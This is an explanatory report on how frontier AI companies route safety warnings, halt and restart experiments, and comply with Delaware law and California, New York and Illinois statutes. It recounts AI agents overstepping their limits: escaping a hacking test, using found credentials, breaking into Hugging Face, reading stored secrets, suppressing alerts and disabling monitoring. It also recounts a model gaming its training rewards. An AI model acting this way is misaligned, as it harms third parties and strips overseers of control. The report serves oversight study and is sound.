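As a recommendation moves up through the company, each level summarizes the doubts about it more briefly. The tester's doubts become a caveat, the caveat becomes the phrase "some residual uncertainty", and the board reads a page on which everyone seems to agree.

Anthropic's rule that internal criticism must accompany the Risk Report is the best published answer to this problem. Anthropic had earlier tried something similar with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models. It published the report with an internal review by two other employees and an independent review by METR, so readers could compare the assessment with the reviewers' views without relying on the authors to summarise them.

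METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report and published both its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the original because that version covered the report as METR first received it. Boards could ask for internal objections to be handled the same way. If an author fixes a problem after a colleague complains, directors should still learn what the first draft got wrong, because that helps them judge how reliable the next first draft will be.

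OpenAI's framework does not require a record of minority views within the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If several members objected to a deployment, the chief executive might receive only a recommendation to go ahead.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

A company can rewrite the promises in its own documents, but Delaware's duty of oversight applies whatever those documents contain. The duty developed through lawsuits in which shareholders sued directors on the company's behalf.

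According to National Law Review, Delaware's Court of Chancery said in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must set up a reporting system and monitor it so that they can deal with "red flags" that point to misconduct.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied the reporting obligation to a company with one dominant risk. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had known of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only food. Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

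Controlling its own models is plausibly mission critical for a frontier AI company. OpenAI has a safety committee, and Anthropic's policy provides for regular reports to its board, so a shareholder would have difficulty bringing the Blue Bell claim against either. A claim would more likely concern a warning that someone saw and ignored, and officers' duties would then be relevant.

In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe a duty of oversight much like that of directors. He refused to dismiss shareholders' claim that David Fairhurst, the global chief people officer of McDonald's from 2015 to 2019, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. McCarter & English describe Fairhurst's job as providing a "safe and respectful workplace". Laster reasoned that a board meets only occasionally,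 so relevant information reaches it in time only if the people who run the company day to day collect it and pass it on.

Under the ruling, an officer must try in good faith to set up information systems within their own area, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. This duty is usually limited to that area, although a serious enough warning elsewhere might also require the officer to speak. Goodwin (2023) called this the first Delaware decision to state expressly that officers have oversight duties. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) treated it as clarifying what many lawyers already believed. Both descriptions seem right, and a head of research would be unwise to count on a later court ruling differently.

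### How the McDonald's case ended

On 1 March 2023, Laster dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors. The shareholders had alleged enough to suggest that the directors knew of the red flags, but the directors had responded, for instance with new training and revised policies. Zalka, Pooler and Glasser (2023), in *New McDonald’s Opinion Provides Directors a Playbook*, read the decision as a guide for boards that receive such warnings.

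The court dismissed the remaining claims, including the one against Fairhurst, on a procedural ground described in Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must first ask the board to bring the case, unless the directors could not judge the request fairly. The McDonald's directors faced no serious threat of liability, so they had the right to decide whether to sue Fairhurst. No court decided whether he had breached his duty. The January ruling assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.

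Even a claim that meets this requirement is hard to win, because the shareholders must prove bad faith. Lexplug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* notes that the standard is the same for officers and directors. Roughly, the officer must have known they were failing in their duty and carried on. Poor judgement, slowness or an inadequate fix are not normally enough. A head of research who reports that a model has escaped its sandbox has probably met the duty, even if the remedy they propose is weak. Telling staff to keep the escape out of the board papers would probably breach it.

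Two other features weaken the duty as a tool for AI safety. Delaware courts have mostly applied it to breaches of law and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risks, as a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses showed. A model that behaves dangerously without breaking any law might count as a business risk, although new AI safety statutes are narrowing that gap. In 2025, Delaware also limited the company records that shareholders can obtain, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers. This gives executives who fear a lawsuit a reason to deliver bad news by phone, which is another argument for rules that require it in writing.

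### Which AI companies Delaware law reaches

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business, are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, were Delaware corporations as of 2025. xAI began as a Nevada company, and Delaware corporate law does not cover Chinese developers.

These companies differ more in who could sue than in the law that applies. Alphabet and Meta have millions of shareholders. Anthropic is privately held, but its planned share sale would create many more potential plaintiffs. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the SSC, is a nonprofit without shareholders, so state attorneys general are the main people who can enforce its directors' duties.

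It is also unclear which research leaders count as officers. A chief research officer who reports to the chief executive very likely does. A vice-president two levels down might argue that they are only an employee, but employees also have duties of loyalty.

The ruling is probably more useful as a standard of conduct than as a threat. It gives a head of research a respectable reason to insist that a warning go further up. If the chief executive is part of the problem, reporting upward presumably means telling the board.

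### Disputed reports to OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Two directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote in The Economist that he had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", as Observer reported in May 2024. In a podcast interview that month, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well these worked.

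The journalist Keach Hagey gave the most specific account in a 2025 book, excerpted in The Wall Street Journal. According to Hagey, Altman told a board meeting in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began a test in India without the joint board's approval. The directors heard about this from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting where nobody had mentioned it. In 2023, Hagey writes, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the joint review. The company's top lawyer told her he did not know where Altman had got that idea.

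Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors while he was its chief scientist and therefore its head of research. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever acknowledged that much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

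Altman said in May 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report.

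The WilmerHale finding concerns the reasons for Altman's dismissal, so it does not settle whether the board received accurate information. A board can be misinformed about a safety approval and still fire someone for a different reason. Toner and McCauley were parties to a bitter dispute, so their general descriptions of Altman deserve some caution. The claim about the three GPT-4 additions is more persuasive because it is specific and the joint board's records could confirm or refute it.

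If Hagey's account is right, the directors discovered the error because one of them asked for the paperwork. A rule could make this routine by requiring anyone who tells the board that a safety body has approved something to attach the approval, with its date, its conditions and the version it covers. This would also protect an honest chief executive, since people misremember approvals.

Sutskever's part in the episode also shows the risk of relying on informal channels. He took his concerns to selected directors privately and late, and they rested partly on second-hand accounts. Altman had no chance to answer them before the board acted. A head of research with a recognised right to report to a safety committee could have raised each incident when it happened.

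OpenAI's first such committee did not offer this. When the company set up the SSC in May 2024, Altman led it, and its members included the new chief scientist and the heads of several safety and security teams. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, told Observer that she did not expect the other members to have anything like an equal voice. OpenAI made the committee independent that September and Altman left it, so a complaint about the chief executive can now go to a committee he does not sit on.

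### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was wrong about a safeguard, apparently without anyone having misled anyone.

In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It relied largely on classifiers that block dangerous conversations as they happen, and also listed manual vetting of the users it had exempted from those classifiers.

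When Anthropic published this, the filters had been off for about nine months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

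The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the exempted conversations. A head of research who looked at the filter's records would have seen nothing wrong, because those conversations were missing from them.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It still changed its rating for February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there are other unknown problems of the same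 kind. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the new rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". That is a little harsh, since Anthropic chose to disclose the mistake.

None of the rules on upward reporting would have helped in February. Nobody appears to have had a red flag to pass on, so an officer with a duty of oversight had little to act on. METR's outside review covered a different section of the report. Anthropic also collects criticism from its staff, but that would have helped only if a staff member had known about the setting. The company later acknowledged that the February report had not considered its contractor platforms as a source of risk.

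In April 2026 an outside tip revealed that a few contractors on the same platforms had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Slow reporting was not the problem here either. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic might have caught the filter gap by comparing the total number of exchanges on all its systems with the number its filters had scored. The difference grew by about 400,000 a day, so it would have been hard to miss. The total has to come from a source other than the filter, such as billing or computing records.

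For each major safeguard, a regular report could give the share of all traffic it covers, every exemption and who approved it, and the date someone last tried to confirm that share from a separate source. The head of research is well placed to supply the list of exemptions, because research teams ask for many of them. If nobody has checked a figure, the author should leave the date blank and not copy the number from the previous report.

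## Stopping an experiment and deciding to restart it

A warning about an experimental model is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June 2026, weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the hacking tests for long.

OpenAI has since set time limits for raising an alert and halting the work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly who decides whether stopped work can resume.

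### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of exercises that tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They escaped through a shared internal service, used login details they found online, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

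The table shows what people at OpenAI knew at each point. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August.

| Date (2026) | What staff learned | Who learned it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI has not identified | OpenAI has described no halt |
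| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network led back to a hacking test and its message board | On-call responders | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | Incident responders and the leaders above them | Staff rebuilt the service, told its maker about the flaw, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
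| 11–13 July | Nothing, as far as is known | Nobody | The break-in ran its course |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident | Staff who deal with Hugging Face as a supplier | They asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence tied the agents to Hugging Face | The wider company | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and made the incident public the next day |

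The responders had most of the important facts on 27 June. They knew that the scanning came from a hacking test and that agents were using the shared service to talk to each other. OpenAI has not explained why they thought the test could continue. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so they may have thought it was just trying hard at the task. OpenAI writes only that the on-call staff "advised" on the test, which leaves it unclear whether they could have stopped it themselves. The finding then did not reach the people who led the response eight days later.

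The restart on 7 July was probably the most damaging decision. Staff had closed the holes they knew about, which is sensible for an ordinary software fault, but these models were searching for holes and found another. The models regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

An earlier halt might not have prevented all the damage. The research model that caused most of it had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access, and stopping one test on 27 June would not have removed what it had already learned. A halt in late May could have done more, because much less of that training had happened, but only one team is known to have seen the signs then.

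### How long it took to stop the agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, according to KQED, shut it down on its own days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, first described the delay in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published in The Straits Times. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's later account confirms the delay, since the break-in ended on 13 July and the company linked it to its agents on 20 July.

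Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. These agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face.

It took much longer to stop the model everywhere. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. The company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another version still running on 29 July and shut that down too. A company needs to be able to list every running copy of a model to be sure that it has stopped them all.

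OpenAI reports that its response teams regularly briefed executive leadership once they understood the scope. It does not say when the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) first heard. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the SSC later reviewed the investigation and the planned fixes. The law sets separate deadlines for notifying the authorities.

### What the outside investigation covered

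Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information. METR stated that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

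The independent investigation covered only the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the work, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation among the excluded subjects. There is good independent evidence about why agents joined the attack, but almost none about why the on-call staff let the June test continue or who approved the July restart. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of those decisions.

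The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised these limits. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI was more open than the headline suggests. It invited the researchers back twice to answer their questions and supply data they had found missing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR also acknowledged that, when making judgement calls about drafting and redaction, it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. That is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the terms of the next investigation.

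### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

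The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may not have been attacks on anyone. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

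According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic's incidents that summer give his first point some support, but other companies' failures do not settle whether OpenAI handled its own warnings properly.

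OpenAI has conceded part of the state's case by accepting in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This supports the allegation that staff missed signs. The allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly is harder to prove because it depends on what senior people had heard. The emails in which two employees warned executives about weak monitoring could be important evidence of that.

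The financial penalties look small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each defendant would pay $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 reported cases as one violation, though a court might count very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and asks for court orders that would change how the company works. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. The lawsuit could therefore reveal who made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, information OpenAI has not disclosed.

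### The 30-minute rule

Before the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on staff who used models for coding and covered research tests much less. The company has since extended it to training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page them at any hour, and whoever receives the page may end the experiment.

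If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the responders seem to have needed a reason to stop the test, and the new rule reverses that burden of proof. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to make a similar change.

If both periods run to their limit, a dangerous experiment could continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, because more than 11 hours passed between when the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face and when they first ran their own commands there. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI built those monitors after studying the incident, an advantage it will not have with the next one.

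An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received the June alert did not stop the test. A second case, in September, is more worrying because it happened under the new rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a Spanish-language report, describes an agent in training that used a gap in its sandbox to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether to stop it and ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule appears to have covered that run, in which case staff missed the limit by about two hours.

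In its August report, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. The confusion in September suggests it had not finished doing so.

It is also hard to tell whether an alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about the company's training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. A tired engineer paged at three in the morning is likely to make the same mistake. It would help if any one of OpenAI's three teams could pause an experiment alone, and if all three had to agree that an alert was false.

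### The 35-second halt

OpenAI introduced a system, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. Every research job must register with it and receive an identifier. When the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room first. Once someone orders a halt, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, which the company uses to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

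OpenAI made two good choices in designing Control Room. It put the halt in the software that runs the models, where a fault in one team's code cannot disable it, because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. If Control Room itself fails, models stop producing output until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied first to research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days.

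CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the halt. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many halts followed false alarms. In September, a faster switch would have made little difference while staff were still deciding whether to use it. Control Room should help more when a monitor orders the halt, which it can do if the problem is severe enough, but only if the monitor is working. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

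Every job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. If an incident disproves a claim in the safety case, the approval should lapse, and the job should not restart until someone has rewritten and reviewed that part. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it follows this rule, or who may reauthorise a job that Control Room has stopped.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

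After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic paused some of its tests and training. Anthropic was responding to three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside hacking tests, and to a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute. It reported the three cases on 30 July.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What allowed work to resume |
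|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and tests, and Astra work that met the new security standard | Stronger isolation, attempts to break it, and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models, apparently | Cutting frontier training off from the live internet |
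| Anthropic, hacking tests | Outside tests of unreleased models, and internal ones briefly | Other evaluations | A monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, stronger sandboxes, and new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, training | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | The rest of its training | A similar monitor; some environments still needed a manual check at the end of August |

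OpenAI and Anthropic both write "we" in their announcements and do not name who ordered any of these pauses. At OpenAI it could have been the chief executive, the chief research officer or the SAG's chair acting in an emergency. If the head of research ordered the August pause, that would be good evidence that someone in that position will accept large delays for safety. If the chief executive had to overrule the head of research, that would be evidence against this.

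Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's August pause also covered work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI checked each type of work before letting it resume, and it moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. That order was sensible, because stopping safety research delays the evidence needed to end the pause.

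The September pause appears to have followed the incident in which the agent contacted an outside chatbot. The pause came less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its August safeguards, so those had not been enough. But OpenAI stopped its most capable models for 11 days after a much smaller incident than the one in July. It then removed live internet access from frontier training altogether, a stronger fix than closing the particular gap. It seems to have learned from the restart of 7 July.

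Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its narrower pause is defensible because, in the cases it reported on 30 July, a third party had mistakenly left internet access open, and the models did not have to break out of anything. But Anthropic also suspected that flaws in its training had contributed, and such flaws can affect work well outside hacking tests.

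Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to saying who can overrule research. In April 2026, its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research "where necessary". Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to help. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. The company does not say who set the criteria or judged whether a team had met them, but the security team, which is outside research, set the priorities.

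### What should allow work to resume

Before restarting, a company should understand why the model misbehaved and whether it learned the behaviour in training. If it did, closing the gap in the sandbox is not enough. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from an earlier version. Rolling back this way is often the best option when a company catches the problem early, but it becomes much more expensive after weeks of training.

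OpenAI used a different test for the long-running model that had posted its results on GitHub. After pausing internal use, the company repeated a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged the cases it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its user's account and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees "without a good reason". OpenAI may have been right about the severity, but its staff also saw small signs of this kind in May.

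Under the new arrangement, the monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether the model may continue. This is reasonable when the monitor has misread a harmless command, but less so when the model may have crossed a security boundary, because the user is waiting for the result and usually cannot see whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.

On-call staff should be able to restart an experiment quickly after a confirmed false alarm. If every restart needed a senior committee's approval, staff would hesitate to stop experiments. If the alert was real, or nobody can explain it, someone outside the research department should decide whether to restart, after hearing from the head of research.

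As a hypothetical example, a company is piloting a model called Heron. At 02:10 on day 11, a monitor reports that Heron has tried to disable a log. A security engineer gets the page at 02:20, cannot explain the attempt, and halts the job at 02:35. The head of research and the chief executive's delegate learn of it immediately, and the chair of the board's safety committee learns of it that morning.

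By noon, investigators have found that the log had filled the disk and that Heron was trying to make room. The head of research asks to restart, since Heron was only trying to finish its task. The delegate first asks the testers to run the same task 50 times with a full disk, and Heron tries to disable the log in nine of the runs. The delegate lets the pilot resume two days later, after engineers move the logs to a machine that Heron cannot reach, but postpones the decision on giving all 600 employees access. The head of research disagrees with the postponement, and the delegate records the objection alongside the decision.

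## What statutes, codes and public commitments require

Three U.S. state laws on frontier AI cover models that a company uses only internally, and all three let the company choose who is responsible for that use. As of early December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice separates the executive who owns a risk from the one who monitors it, and gives the head of research as an example of an owner. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the nearest deadlines, but it is voluntary.

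### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

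The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself need not publish a transparency report about it. Three other duties do reach internal use:

- **Framework.** A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally".
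- **Summaries.** Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.
- **Incidents.** Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

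Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's governance framework uses nearly the same threshold.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a framework that requires "appropriate" review is much harder to break than one that requires the chief executive's signature before staff get access. The fine is small even for a company that only just qualifies as large, for which $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

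A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on filters that, unknown to the company, were not running on its contractor platforms. The exception would probably protect Anthropic, although a prosecutor could ask whether it was reasonable not to have checked. A head of research who supplies figures for such a report therefore has a legal reason to say when they were last verified.

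SB 53 protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for taking a reasonable concern about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer accused in a report does not receive it. Researchers outside the protected group, including many who use an experimental model every day, rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

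The act requires "internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out its framework. It does not require a named person to run them, and its penalties apply to the company.

### Which incidents a company must report

The deadlines matter only if an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, which is narrow. AGORA's text lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
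2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

New York and Illinois use the same four. Only the last is likely to apply to most internal incidents, because the others require physical harm or, on the most natural reading, catastrophic harm.

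OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category could apply, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test rather than a test of deception. But a lawyer for the company could argue that the agents broke out of their environment without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

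The legal definition is narrow for a good reason, since a regulator that received a report of every sandbox escape would soon stop reading them. But because it is narrow, the head of research should not use it to decide what executives hear. The company's lawyers can apply it only after someone has described the event to them.

### New York's RAISE Act as amended

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then replaced its text with one closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. New York's wording on the required frameworks is slightly stricter, although Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks identical. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in New York, but only how it "approaches" each subject in California.

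The larger differences are in timing and registration. The amended text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, so delaying a formal decision does not extend the deadline. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

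Under New York's RAISE Act, reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert, explains that large developers must also send that office a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months. They need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California they only have to announce one.

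From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's main owners and names three contacts. These are the only people the act requires a company to name. The contacts receive questions from the government, which a junior lawyer could do, and they need not have any say over whether staff may use a model.

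Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act does not protect staff who report concerns, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company that kept an experimental model entirely in California might be able to argue that the act doesn't apply, but this would be harder for a company with a research office in Manhattan.

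### Illinois SB 315 and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). The state senate had voted for it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, incident reporting and registration begin on 1 January 2027, and the duty to publish and follow a framework begins a year later. Companies must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within the usual 24 hours if danger is imminent. The Act sets no separate start date for the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, so they presumably begin in 2027.

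The main novelty of the Illinois law is its annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, it must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

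The audit report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. This is the closest any of the three states comes to requiring a responsible person. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act does not define "internal controls", and reads the senior personnel passage as referring to implementation of the framework. But the act's list of what a framework must contain includes no separate duty to designate anyone. An auditor who found that nobody senior was in charge would have to describe that in a public report, but it is unclear whether the company would have broken the law.

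Even so, the word "empowerment" should help auditors, who can ask which person approved an experimental model for staff use and whether that person could have refused. OpenAI did not answer either question in its public account of GPT-6 Astra.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and misleading statements, but not the next section, which contains the duty to report incidents. An auditor can examine how a company plans to identify and respond to incidents, since the company's framework must describe that, but does not have to check whether the company reported the incidents it had.

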